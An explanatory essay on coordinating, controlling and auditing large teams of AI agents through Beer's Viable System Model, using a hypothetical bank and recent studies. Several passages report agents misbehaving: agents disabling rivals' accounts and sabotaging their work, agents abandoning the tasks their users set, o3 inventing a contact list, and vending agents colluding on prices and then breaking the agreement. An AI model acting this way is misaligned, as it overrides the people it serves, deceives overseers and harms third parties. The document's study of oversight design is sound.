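Agents that coordinate put effort into messages that they could have put into the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four types of team. They tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team type, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and overall computing budget. In the table, a turn is one step of reasoning and response. A coordination failure is a misread message, a clash over who does what, or a disagreement about the current state of the work.

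| Arrangement | Mean success | Turns per task | Coordination failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | None possible |
| Separate agents, results combined at the end | 37.0% | 11.4 | 0% |
| Agents that debate as equals | 47.7% | 26.1 | 3.2% |
| Agents under an orchestrator | 46.3% | 27.7 | 1.8% |
| Orchestrator plus direct contact between agents | 45.2% | 44.3 | 12.4% |

On average, the teams that coordinated did about as well as a single agent but took roughly four to six times as many turns. Results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, an orchestrated team scored 0.631 and a single agent scored 0.349, because the team's agents could study news, company filings and operations separately before combining their findings.

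In a planning task set in Minecraft, every type of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. A single agent could make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. In a team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and only the third did anything necessary.

Teams also tended to help less where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. This is the study's best-supported pattern. Many of the other statistical relationships weakened when Kim and colleagues accounted for having only six benchmarks.

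They also report that separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times and orchestrated agents only 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra work caused by failures between agents. Measured by failed tasks, amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. The largest teams had nine agents, and the models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now well behind the frontier. Any estimate of the overhead of coordinating 25 agents, let alone 1,000, is still an extrapolation.

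### Does a team need a leader?

Kim and colleagues gave each team a single task. The bank's teams have their own customers and targets, which makes them more like the agents in *Worse Together*, which each served a different user but shared one resource. Paliskara and colleagues compared teams of such agents with a single agent that served everyone. The table gives their results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings. In the fourth, group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured the special request about twice as often as the teams did.

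| Shared resource | Measure | Separate agents that could talk | One agent for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget for 4 to 16 researchers | Share of the best possible value | 30% | 64% |
| Queue for code changes before a deadline | Share of the best possible value | 81% | 92% |
| Fully booked clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |

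With the computing budget, much of the trouble was that agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 that did anything at all fell from 66 per cent to 10 per cent. Adding a leader, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, improved the Claude teams at every size. It seems no agent had been deciding which jobs mattered most, which is the responsibility of control in Beer's model.

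A leader was less useful where a rule could do the same job. In the queue for code changes, a team with a leader reached 97 per cent of the best possible value once every agent knew the release manager's priorities and the leader had cut the last change. Opus agents that knew the priorities did about as well without a leader, as did Sonnet agents that were also told to drop the last change. These tests had only five runs in each of three scenarios, but they fit Beer's distinction well. Someone with authority has to set the priorities, and the agents can then apply them without further instructions. For the group orders, letting only a leader place the order made almost no difference, but the check for unread messages did make a difference.

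Direct messages did not always help either. In the clinic, agents running on four of the five models did at least as well when they could not message one another, probably because they shared a calendar and patient notes. Opus teams succeeded 81.0 per cent of the time without messaging and 69.5 per cent with it.

New instructions raised the clinic score of the team whose agents talked to each other from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above that of the single agent. This is weaker evidence for coordination than it looks, because every successful set of instructions included a stricter rule about booking urgent patients on the same day, and for Opus the other instructions made little difference. The agents had mostly been making poor decisions about their own patients, which is a fault in operations rather than coordination.

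### Duplicated work in the AI Village

The AI Village is a long-running experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals, such as raising money for charity. The research initiative AI Digest started it in April 2025 with four agents running two hours a day. *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) reports that it has since grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day.

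According to AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire*, about nine agents all started writing a standard piece of code for the village's projects at once on day 322. They ended up with competing versions and argued over whether one of the versions existed.

Three days later, at least twelve agents added entries to a single file recording the village's history. They avoided most conflicts by reserving ranges of entry numbers in the chat, fetching the latest version before saving, and announcing when they had finished. They had themselves devised something close to a lock. The file grew from 276 entries to 487 in a day, but the work took most of the village's capacity. A Claude model wrote this account, and AI Digest warns that it may contain inaccuracies.

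Kozobarich, who followed the village as an outside observer, found that its records often did not help agents coordinate. Agents wrote guides for newcomers but did not point newcomers to them, and they wrote down lessons that they later rediscovered. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that, in a few trials, a single agent working on one of the village's goals was typically about as effective as the whole village. These trials were not controlled experiments, but their results agree with the averages Kim and colleagues found.

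### Too little coordination and too much

Pérez Ríos's list of organisational disorders includes units that behave as if they existed only to pursue their own goals. Anthropic produced an extreme case by telling three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work.

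Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a game over 12 hours. Agents running on older models edited the same files, produced conflicting changes and abandoned many of them. Agents on most of the newer models avoided such conflicts by rarely editing one another's files. Only agents on Claude Sonnet 5 shared much of their work and also had a high rate of accepted changes. Few conflicts can therefore mean either that agents are coordinating well or that they are barely working together.

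Pérez Ríos calls the opposite disorder an authoritarian System 2, in which coordination controls the units instead of supporting them. Suppose a few agents at the bank that maintain the standard format for refund requests begin rejecting any request that doesn't fit it. Customers with unusual problems then stop getting refunds, although nobody with authority over refunds decided this. A coordination rule can reasonably settle which agent acts and when, but if it also changes what customers receive, someone in control or policy should have approved it.

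Coordination can also take time away from the work it is supposed to support. Kozobarich describes an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall in which agents wrote a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents eventually spent more time debating procedure than making policy.

The dispute over programming languages shows how easily agents can go from coordinating their work to deciding policy. In 98 per cent of runs with Claude Mythos 5, the agents ended the conflict with a truce. In several of these runs, they held a contest over which version of the program ran best, and the losers gave up the task that their own users had set. This was much better than sabotage, but the decision belonged to the people who gave the instructions. No lock or schedule could have settled the dispute, because only one language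 could be chosen.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Even when coordination works as intended, agents can agree on a wrong answer. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tested how forced agreement affects forecasts. They used one model, Claude Opus 4.6, with the same tools and basic prompt throughout, and changed only how the agents worked together. The agents estimated the chances of 100 events on which people had placed bets, without searching the web. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better.

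| Arrangement | Score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline of research, analysis and forecast | 0.153 | $0.36 |
| Three separate forecasts, averaged | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator with specialists | 0.162 | $0.31 |
| Debate | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Discussion until the agents agree | 0.181 | $0.10 |

Agents that were forced to agree made the worst forecasts. On whether the actress Renate Reinsve would receive a Best Actress nomination, they began with different estimates and converged on 35 per cent, while the other four arrangements gave chances of 83 to 87 per cent. She was nominated, so forced agreement scored about 0.42 on that question and the others scored about 0.02 or 0.03, where lower is better. Across all 100 questions, however, none of the differences between arrangements was statistically significant, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that confirming that forced agreement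 is worse would take about 500 questions.

Anthropic found a stronger effect when it divided the facts among the four agents in each group. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong choice, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, but groups running on the other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

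Agents in the AI Village have also agreed on things that were false. OpenAI's o3 once invented a contact list of 93 people, and Tekofsky reports that the other agents believed it existed and lost more than eight hours to it. For about a year, many agents believed that only administrators could publish the village's web pages. The belief spread through the village's handbook, and agents had to correct it in 18 files. Better shared records would have spread it faster, just as they would help agents coordinate for a purpose that nobody had authorised. Claude Opus 4.6 eventually discovered that any agent could publish the pages of a project it had created, and a human administrator confirmed this. Somebody had to check the system itself, because the handbook contained the same mistake.

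## Who manages the whole, and who checks the reports?

The AI Village's false rule about web pages lasted for about a year because the shared handbook repeated it. Coordination relies on the shared records, so it could not have exposed the mistake. In Beer's model, audit is responsible for finding such mistakes. It belongs to control, the function that manages the operating units as a whole.

The agents' combined actions need separate oversight because limits that are sensible for each agent can allow too much in total. Suppose each of the bank's 1,000 agents may pay customers up to $200 a day as compensation for poor service. If every agent used its full allowance, the bank would pay out $200,000 in a day without any agent breaking a rule. A shared daily budget of $50,000 would prevent this, but then somebody has to decide how much each team gets.

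### Setting limits without doing the work

Control cannot settle every case itself because no centre can process enough variety to direct each action in detail, a reason *Pathways to AGI* takes from Beer. Control can instead set limits, let agents decide freely within them, and deal only with the cases that fall outside them.

*Organizational Control Layer* (2026) describes software that works this way, checking each action an agent proposes before it takes effect. One set of rules determines which agent may propose, revise or authorise a decision. A gate then compares the proposal with the organisation's constraints. The software lets the action through, sends it back for revision, blocks it or passes it up to someone with more authority, and it records the reason. At the bank, a $40 refund might go straight through while a $4,000 refund waits for a person.

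The limits can also change as an agent builds up a record. In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (September 2026) propose that banks separate what an agent is able to do from what it has authority to do. They define five levels of authority. At the lowest, a person reviews every output before it takes effect, and at the highest, people review only exceptions and past work. A person must approve each promotion on the evidence, but a violation can trigger an immediate demotion. The three work at the AI lab of Santander, a Spanish bank, and present the design as a research proposal that still needs testing in practice.

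### Lending programs that discriminate together

The same researchers simulated a harm that appears only in the combined result. In their simulation, 200 lending programs judge applicants from two equally creditworthy groups. One group has "thin files", or short credit histories, so the programs' estimates for its members are less certain. Each program subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. Leaving out random noise, its rule is

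score = estimate − λ × uncertainty

where λ sets how strongly the program avoids uncertainty. Suppose two applicants both have an estimate of 0.8 and need a score of 0.5 to get a loan. In the simulation, uncertainty is 0.30 for ordinary files and 0.65 for thin ones. If λ is 0.3, the applicants score 0.71 and about 0.61, and both get loans. If λ rises to 0.6, they score 0.62 and 0.41, and the applicant with the thin file is refused.

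The check on each program tested only whether it treated applicants with the same score alike. Every decision by every program passed. But all 200 programs responded to the same figure for the bank's loan losses, so they became more cautious at the same time. The gap between the two groups' approval rates grew from 5 percentage points to 41.

In another version, a monitor tracked the approval gap across the whole bank. Whenever it exceeded 5 points, the monitor reduced the authority of a tenth of the programs and applied a correction proportional to the excess. The gap then stayed at 5.2 points.

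The monitor's task was easy because it could measure the true gap immediately and its corrections cost the bank nothing. The programs were also short formulas rather than language models. The discrimination resulted from checking decisions for consistency without also checking outcomes. The number of agents did not cause it, since a single program using the same formula would have disadvantaged the same applicants. But dividing the work among many agents makes this mistake easier, because each team can check its own decisions without anyone measuring the approval gap across the whole bank. Under fair-lending law, the bank can be held responsible for that gap even if no single program broke a rule.

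de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues also propose a more general monitor, which compares the mix of decisions agents are making with the mix the bank expects. Its score is

M = 1 − D / ln 2

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ. M is 1 if the mixes are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. In a simulation, this monitor gave a median of 65 steps' warning before forbidden decisions became common, compared with 12 for a monitor that counted only forbidden decisions. But the researchers had built the simulation so that harmless decisions shifted first. The result shows that the score can give early warning of trouble that starts this way, and leaves open how often real trouble does.

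### A manager for the shopkeeper

In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claudius lost money, and staff talked it into selling goods at a loss. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added a chief executive agent called Seymour Cash. Cash set sales targets, received Claudius's reports and told Claudius that all financial decisions needed Cash's approval.

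After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items by half. Judged by discounts alone, Cash would have seemed a strict manager, but it refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Both gave up the whole price of an item, whereas a discount would have given up only part.

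The shop began to make money, but it had also received newer models, a customer database, better web access and a display of what each item had cost. Anthropic suspects the profits came despite the chief executive. It gives more credit to a procedure that made Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them. It also found that an agent for designing merchandise worked well, partly because its job was clearly distinct from Claudius's.

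Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. When an engineer suggested a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price agreed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead. A member of staff had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. On some nights, the two agents drifted into long exchanges about "eternal transcendence", which Anthropic eventually curbed with firmer instructions.

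Because so many things changed at once, nobody can tell from this one shop how much a better manager would have helped. But the onion contract shows why a second approval may add little if the approver reasons the same way as the agent making the request.

### Why control needs a separate audit

Control learns about operations mostly from reports, which are usually written by the agents doing the work. These reports can mislead even when the agents are honest. An agent that believes it has refunded a customer will report a refund, even if the payment failed. A longer report would describe the same mistaken belief in more detail, so someone has to check the customer's account.

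*Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) suggests further checks for teams of agents. Its auditing program looks for duplicate work, tasks given to an agent clearly worse than the best available, tasks blocked by unfinished ones, missing evidence, incomplete submissions, and work marked as finished with nothing to support it. In the experiments, each agent's proposal is recorded before the program can change it. Otherwise, the program could repair a fault and then be credited with correctly finding none.

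The bank faces the same problem if one component both corrects work and reports on its quality. de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues use the finance industry's usual answer, the three lines of defence. The first line is the business staff who run the agents and are responsible for the results for customers. The second is risk and compliance staff, who set risk policy and challenge the business's figures. The third is internal audit, which examines whether the controls work. The board and senior managers remain accountable. Internal audit is not responsible for changes to the agents' policies, presumably so that it never has to audit its own decisions.

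### An experiment in restricting what agents see

Software can enforce this kind of separation more strictly than an office can, because an agent with no tool for opening a file cannot read it, while an accountant who promises not to look might still do so. Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, used this difference to build the Perseverance Composition Engine, a group of seven agents that produces documents from sources a user supplies. Three of the agents do the writing and checking.

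| Agent | Job | Sees the draft | Sees the sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer | Writes and revises the document | Yes | Yes |
| Corroborator | Checks whether the sources support its claims | Yes | Yes |
| Critic | Scores its argument and clarity out of 100 | Yes | No |

The other four agents deal with the user, route the work, organise documents and condense long histories. Waites kept the sources from the Critic because a reader who knows that good evidence exists may forgive a draft that fails to present it. A draft reaches the Critic only after the Corroborator has accepted its claims, and it needs a score of about 85 to pass. If it scores lower, it goes back to the Composer with comments.

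The system ran 474 small projects. It completed 327 and failed on 86, while 60 ended early and one was still in progress. The Corroborator checked 733 documents and judged that 381 (52 per cent) contained at least one unsupported claim. In the 98 projects with a full set of scores, the Critic's score rose by an average of 24.9 points between the first and last drafts, a relative improvement of 79 per cent. Completed projects cost an average of $0.29.

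In one project, the user asked for a summary of a literature review but supplied only a list of search results. The Composer first invented themes, which the Corroborator rejected. The Composer then asked for clarification. Its third attempt was a plain bibliography, which the Critic scored 28. Its fourth, in which it declined to invent a summary and offered four alternatives, scored 85.

A Corroborator that tossed a coin would also accept about half the documents, so the nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents can't by itself establish the real quality control that Waites sees in it. No panel of human experts checked the Corroborator's verdicts. Part of the rise in scores follows from the procedure, which sent drafts back until the Critic was satisfied. Waites did not compare the system with a single agent, or with a Critic that could see the sources. Every agent ran on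 a Claude 4.5 model, a person supervised the work, and the system wrote the paper about itself. The project shows that restricting access is practical and takes few resources, but whether it makes documents more accurate is still unknown.

### What nine judges are worth

Agents with different instructions and information may still make the same mistakes if they run on similar models. A formula from survey statistics estimates how much this reduces the value of a panel of n judges:

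effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if one judge's mistakes don't help predict another's, and 1 if the judges always fail on the same items. The formula follows from the variance of an average. For n independent judges, that variance is a single judge's variance divided by n, and correlation multiplies it by 1 + (n − 1)r. The number of effective votes is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance.

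Nine judges with r = 0.44 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two, independent judges. A hundred such judges would be equivalent to 2.2. However many judges the bank adds, this number cannot exceed 1/r, which is about 2.3.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation for nine models from seven companies. Each model judged 1,000 items in each of four tests. In the first two tests, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose which of two explanations fits better, and in the fourth, the better of two answers.

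| Test | Average correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority | Accuracy of the best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been about 94 per cent accurate by majority vote. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better, but identifying that judge requires items with known answers.

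Using models from different companies made little difference. On MNLI, the average correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the average correlation to 0.46. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, while Kohli calculates that nine independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02 per cent of the time.

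Panels of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the first three tests. That comparison favours people because the correct answer in those tests was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The judges were older models choosing between fixed answers, and auditors working through an account history may make different kinds of mistakes. Even so, the bank should not treat unanimous approval by nine agents as nine separate confirmations.

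### Grading an auditor's independence

The bank needs its auditor's errors to differ from those of the agents it audits, which is a separate matter from how much the auditors differ among themselves. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give the chance that both an agent and its auditor miss a fault. If each alone misses a fraction p, the chance that both do is

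p² + r × p(1 − p)

Suppose 1,000 of the bank's cases contain a fault, and the agents and the auditor each miss 10 per cent of them. Of the 100 faults the agents miss, an independent auditor would also miss 10. An auditor whose misses correlate with the agents' at r = 0.44 would miss about 50, and one at r = 1 would miss all 100. All three auditors are equally accurate, but the first would catch 90 of the faults the agents missed and the third would catch none.

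The correlation of 0.44 is an estimate. Ghanem and Al-Bander derived it from Kohli's finding that nine judges were worth about two independent votes. Nobody has measured the correlation between working agents and their auditors.

They propose grading an audit from 0 to 3 on three aspects of independence.

| Aspect | Grade 0 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the auditor | The agent or its operators review their own work | An outside party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor and can enforce its access |
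| What the auditor shares with the agent | The same model, instructions, tools and hosting | No shared AI model, and a separate route to the data |
| Who could have altered the evidence | The agent, because the evidence is its own account | Nobody without breaking into secure hardware that certifies how the record was made |

The whole audit gets the lowest of its three grades, because one weakness may be enough to make its conclusion worthless. An auditor appointed by a regulator would get 0 if it used the bank's model to read the agents' own reports. An internal audit team that relied on a second agent from the same model family would also get 0.

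Ghanem and Al-Bander quantify this with a model of four kinds of fault. An outside firm using the bank's own model family would catch and report 8.9 per cent of missed faults of the kind it handled worst. An internal team with different models, a program that applies fixed rules, and protected records would manage 51.6 per cent. These percentages depend on assumptions, including that 90 per cent of a same-family auditor's misses have the same cause as the agent's. Readers of an audit need all three grades, because the overall grade can mislead. In the model, the internal team gets an overall grade of 1, yet it does better than an audit graded 2 on every aspect, which manages 45.8 per cent.

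The program with fixed rules is probably the easiest improvement for the bank to make. A few lines of code can compare reported refunds with the accounts without using a language model, so the check would not share one with the agents. The code would not detect a rude message or an unfair refusal, so the bank would still need other checks. Protected evidence can also be incomplete, since a genuine, unaltered log of the morning's cases does not cover the afternoon's. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to state what it covers and leaves out. They also want a named person to sign the audit's conclusion and to have the power to withhold it.

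### Five conditions for an audit

Even a fully independent auditor can fail if the system does not keep the right records. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company's agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient complains that the email disclosed private information. The paper sets out five conditions for reaching a sound verdict on what happened, each of which can fail while the others hold.

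| Condition | The auditor's question | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows a database search, but not its terms or results |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits an earlier draft that a rule blocked, and the approval of the second |
| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | The log has no field for an approval that the rules require |
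| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the agent that sent the email, but not the one that delegated the task |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Someone could have edited the log without leaving a trace |

An auditor checking a policy may find that the agents complied, that they broke a rule, or that the log doesn't contain enough information to tell. If refunds over $1,000 need approval but the log has no field for approvals, the auditor can't tell from the log whether the agents obeyed, however many entries it has. Before designing the log, the bank therefore has to decide which rules it will want to check.

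Software can protect the record by adding to each entry a short code calculated from the previous one. If someone changes an old entry, the code in the next entry no longer matches it. Adding digital signatures lets an outsider verify the record without trusting the system that produced it.

These protections need not slow agents down much. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a program that checks and records each tool call before it runs. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. It stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls, a rate that could still overwhelm a few human reviewers at the bank. Its weakest point is that it records which agent acted but not the full chain of delegation behind the action, which may be long in an organisation of 1,000 agents.

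### When control or audit goes wrong

In *The Viable System Model and the Taxonomy of Organizational Pathologies*, Pérez Ríos describes a control function that takes over the work of operations, coordination and audit. Suppose the bank's orchestrator tried to approve all 20,000 cases a day itself. At ten seconds each, this would take more than 55 hours, so it would have to delay customers or approve cases without examining them. The bank could run several copies of the orchestrator, but they would need coordinating and would share the same blind spots. Beer counted coordination and audit among six channels that help management absorb the variety of the operating units. An orchestrator that does both jobs itself loses much of that help and audits its own decisions.

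Control can also be too weak to make the teams work as one organisation. Suppose one team at the bank can mark cases as urgent, and another can pay urgent cases without further approval. Both teams can follow their rules and still pay out money that nobody has approved. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues recommend keeping a map of which agents delegate to one another and share data or tools. Somebody with authority over both teams still has to read the map and change the permissions.

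Pérez Ríos warns that without an audit function, undesirable behaviour can continue in operations. The bank can't count on its agents to do the checking unasked, since experiments have found that agents in teams often leave it to one another. An appointed auditor may still be poor at the job, so staff can test it on a mix of known faults and sound cases. The sound cases are needed because an auditor that flagged everything would find every fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore ask auditors whose performance has been measured to publish their false alarm rate alongside their detection rate.

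## What goes unseen when no component looks ahead?

Audit checks work already done. An auditor at the bank can compare last week's refunds with the accounts and confirm that every one was correct, but has no reason to notice that a law taking effect in March will require a different procedure. Noticing such changes is part of anticipation, which is System 4 in Beer's model.

### What anticipation has to watch

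Most human firms already employ people to follow changes in their customers and the law. An AI organisation also has to watch the models it runs on. In *E-Commerce Bench*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026), many of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen models, gave agents ¥100,000 and a simulated year to run online shops. They tested four Qwen releases with the same tools. Qwen3.5-Plus finished with an average of ¥1,100, Qwen3.6-Plus with ¥47,000, Qwen3.7-Max with ¥165,000 and Qwen3.8-Max-Preview with ¥416,000. The last two belong to a different product line, so newer technology doesn't explain all of the difference. Even so, an organisation that replaces one model with another may gain abilities that nobody planned for.

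The organisation's abilities also grow between upgrades, as agents add procedures and tools. An agent that could only read account records last year may now be able to write a program that searches all of them. The component that looks ahead therefore has to monitor the organisation itself as well as its surroundings.

The newest subject is other organisations' agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, examines them. It sorts systems into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

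| Tier | Who governs the agents | What trust rests on | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs them all | Knowing where each agent came from | The 1,000 case agents |
| Federated | Several organisations, under agreed rules | The shared framework | A card company's agent, working under a contract |
| Open | No common authority | Verification, if it is possible | An unknown customer's assistant |

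Reid and colleagues warn that organisations may put a system in the wrong tier if they built it to deal with people. When a customer starts using an AI assistant to contact a bank, the system gains an agent that the bank does not govern. The bank now faces risks that its controls were not designed for, even if it has changed nothing and its own agents are working perfectly.

Some of these risks come from the boundary between organisations. Two agents can exchange a correctly formatted message and still interpret the word "authorised" differently. Each organisation's logs cover only its own side, and neither can undo a transaction without the other's help. Many agents may also respond to the same signal at once, so a news story about hidden fees could bring the bank thousands of disputes in an afternoon.

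Rivals' agents may also propose arrangements that the bank would never approve. In a competition run by Andon Labs, three models managed rival vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), they began coordinating prices after learning they would compete on the same busy street. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. In many countries, it would be illegal for real competitors to agree on a minimum price.

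Much of this is still a forecast. In mid-2026, the companies Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected agents to one another on purpose, and in several of the report's commercial examples the other party is still usually a person. Customers' assistants are the exception, because people can start using them without asking any company's risk department.

### Why task agents do not look ahead

A case agent at the bank starts work when a dispute arrives and stops when it has settled it. The bank measures the agent's speed, accuracy and cost. If a customer's assistant files a dispute over 40 cents, the agent settles it and moves on. Forty agents may each see a few such disputes, but none of them is assigned to check whether there are more than last month.

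Before an agent starts work, somebody or something has to decide whether the situation calls for action. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls this missing step the activation problem. Most current agents act in response to an external trigger, such as a request, an event or a schedule, though they can then carry out long and difficult work.

Ferreira wants agents to make this decision themselves by comparing what they observe with their standing commitments. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, and an organisation doesn't need to wait for such agents. A weekly scan is also triggered from outside, but it would find the 40-cent disputes. The bank needs someone to schedule the scan and someone to read the result.

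The tests that developers use give agents little practice at watching for change. *Business Arena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that run businesses, describes long programming tests as fixed environments, where a correct answer exists and the world does not change while the agent works. An agent can do very well on such tests without ever having to notice that a previously correct answer has become wrong.

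### Beer's ratios

In *Brain of the Firm*, Beer distinguished three levels of achievement as a way to measure what a manager focused only on the present misses. Actual output is what the organisation does now. Capability is what it could do now with its existing resources and constraints. Potential is what it could feasibly do by developing its resources and removing constraints.

The bank's agents settle 19,000 cases a day and could settle 20,000. Suppose better tools and simpler procedures could raise that limit to 24,000. Then a new model comes out, and 50,000 becomes feasible.

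| | Before the new model | After the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Actual output | 19,000 | 19,000 |
| Capability | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Potential | 24,000 | 50,000 |
| Productivity (actual ÷ capability) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Latency (capability ÷ potential) | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Performance (actual ÷ potential) | 0.79 | 0.38 |

"Latency" here means the share of the organisation's potential that its present arrangements can use, rather than a delay. Performance is productivity multiplied by latency, so it has halved although nobody at the bank is working any worse.

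The control function manages existing resources under existing constraints, so it measures only productivity. By that measure, the bank has 5 per cent left to gain. A competitor that adopts the new model may soon offer the same service at a fraction of the cost, and the bank's managers would have had no warning from their own figures.

The ratios also matter for governability. Before the new model, further development could have increased the number of cases the bank's agents can settle by at most 4,000 a day. With the new model, it could increase that number by up to 30,000. If the bank has planned its human review around 20,000 cases, a routine upgrade could overwhelm the reviewers. The bank might sensibly leave most of the new potential unused, but it can only decide to do so if somebody has told it that the potential exists.

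Potential is also the hardest of the three figures to determine. The bank can count its settled cases and test its capability on a busy day, but 50,000 is an estimate for an arrangement that doesn't exist yet. Someone who dislikes change can keep latency high by underestimating potential. The estimate therefore needs a date, stated assumptions and a later comparison with what happened.

### Four oversight gaps

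**Monitors built for past failures.** Organisations tend to add an alarm after something has gone wrong. If the bank once paid refunds twice, it will now have a good detector for double refunds. The 40-cent disputes don't set off an alarm because each one is valid and each agent settles it correctly. The bank can learn only so much from other companies because, as Reid and colleagues note, the subtle failures companies find internally rarely become public.

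A permission can remain in force after the reason for it has ended. Suppose that during a payment failure the bank lets agents waive fees of up to $50 without approval. The failure ends, but nobody has the job of withdrawing the permission. A year later, customers' assistants have learned that asking for a waiver usually works. An auditor would find every waiver within the rules, because the outdated rule still allows them.

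Withdrawing the permission may not end the problem at once, because when several agents have passed along a long task, some may keep using a permission they checked at the start. Reid and colleagues say that a change in permissions has to interrupt work already under way.

Slow changes can stay below every alarm threshold. Suppose customers' assistants file 300 disputes a day and the number grows by 3 per cent a week. An alarm set for a weekly rise of 10 per cent will stay silent, even though the number will grow about 4.7-fold (1.03⁵²) in a year, to roughly 1,400 a day. Setting the alarm at 3 per cent would cause constant false alarms from ordinary variation. It works better to compare the number with its level on a fixed date. An alarm for a 50 per cent rise since the last annual review would go off in week 14.

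Slow changes of this kind inside the organisation include the shifts in meaning that format checks miss. Reid and colleagues call these shared-understanding drift, and point out that there may be no first mistake for an investigator to find.

**Warnings too late to leave a choice.** The growing disputes would use up the bank's spare capacity of 1,000 cases a day in week 50, if everything else stayed the same. If adding capacity takes twelve weeks, someone has to decide by week 38. In general, the latest useful warning comes at

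time of the trouble − time needed to respond

In week 38, the agents are settling about 19,600 cases a day, so productivity, Control's main figure, has risen from 0.95 to 0.98. It looks better than ever just when the bank needs to act. The responsible people could still add capacity, change how the bank handles tiny disputes, or agree terms with the companies that make the assistants. By week 50, they are still in charge on paper, but because they did not act earlier, the more important choices are gone and they can only choose which customers will wait.

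### What business simulations show about foresight

Several research groups have tested whether agents can run a business for months or years of simulated time. Andon Labs began the best-known series of these tests with a single vending machine. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version, in which an agent runs the machine for a year and must deal with dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries. The score is the average of five runs.

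Later simulations are larger. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent 20 vending machines with a shared warehouse. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had agents run a software company while customers' tastes, competitors and the economy kept changing. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) put agents in charge of a company's finances through expansions and recessions.

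| Simulation | Business | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 20 vending machines | 180 days | One of five models beat a simple program with fixed rules |
| Fan and colleagues | Up to four online shops | 365 days | 10 of 90 runs ended in bankruptcy |
| Chen and colleagues | A software company | 500 days | Three models beat the starting cash in their best runs, but none beat a program with fixed rules |
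| Han and colleagues | Company finances | 132 months | 16 per cent of runs survived |

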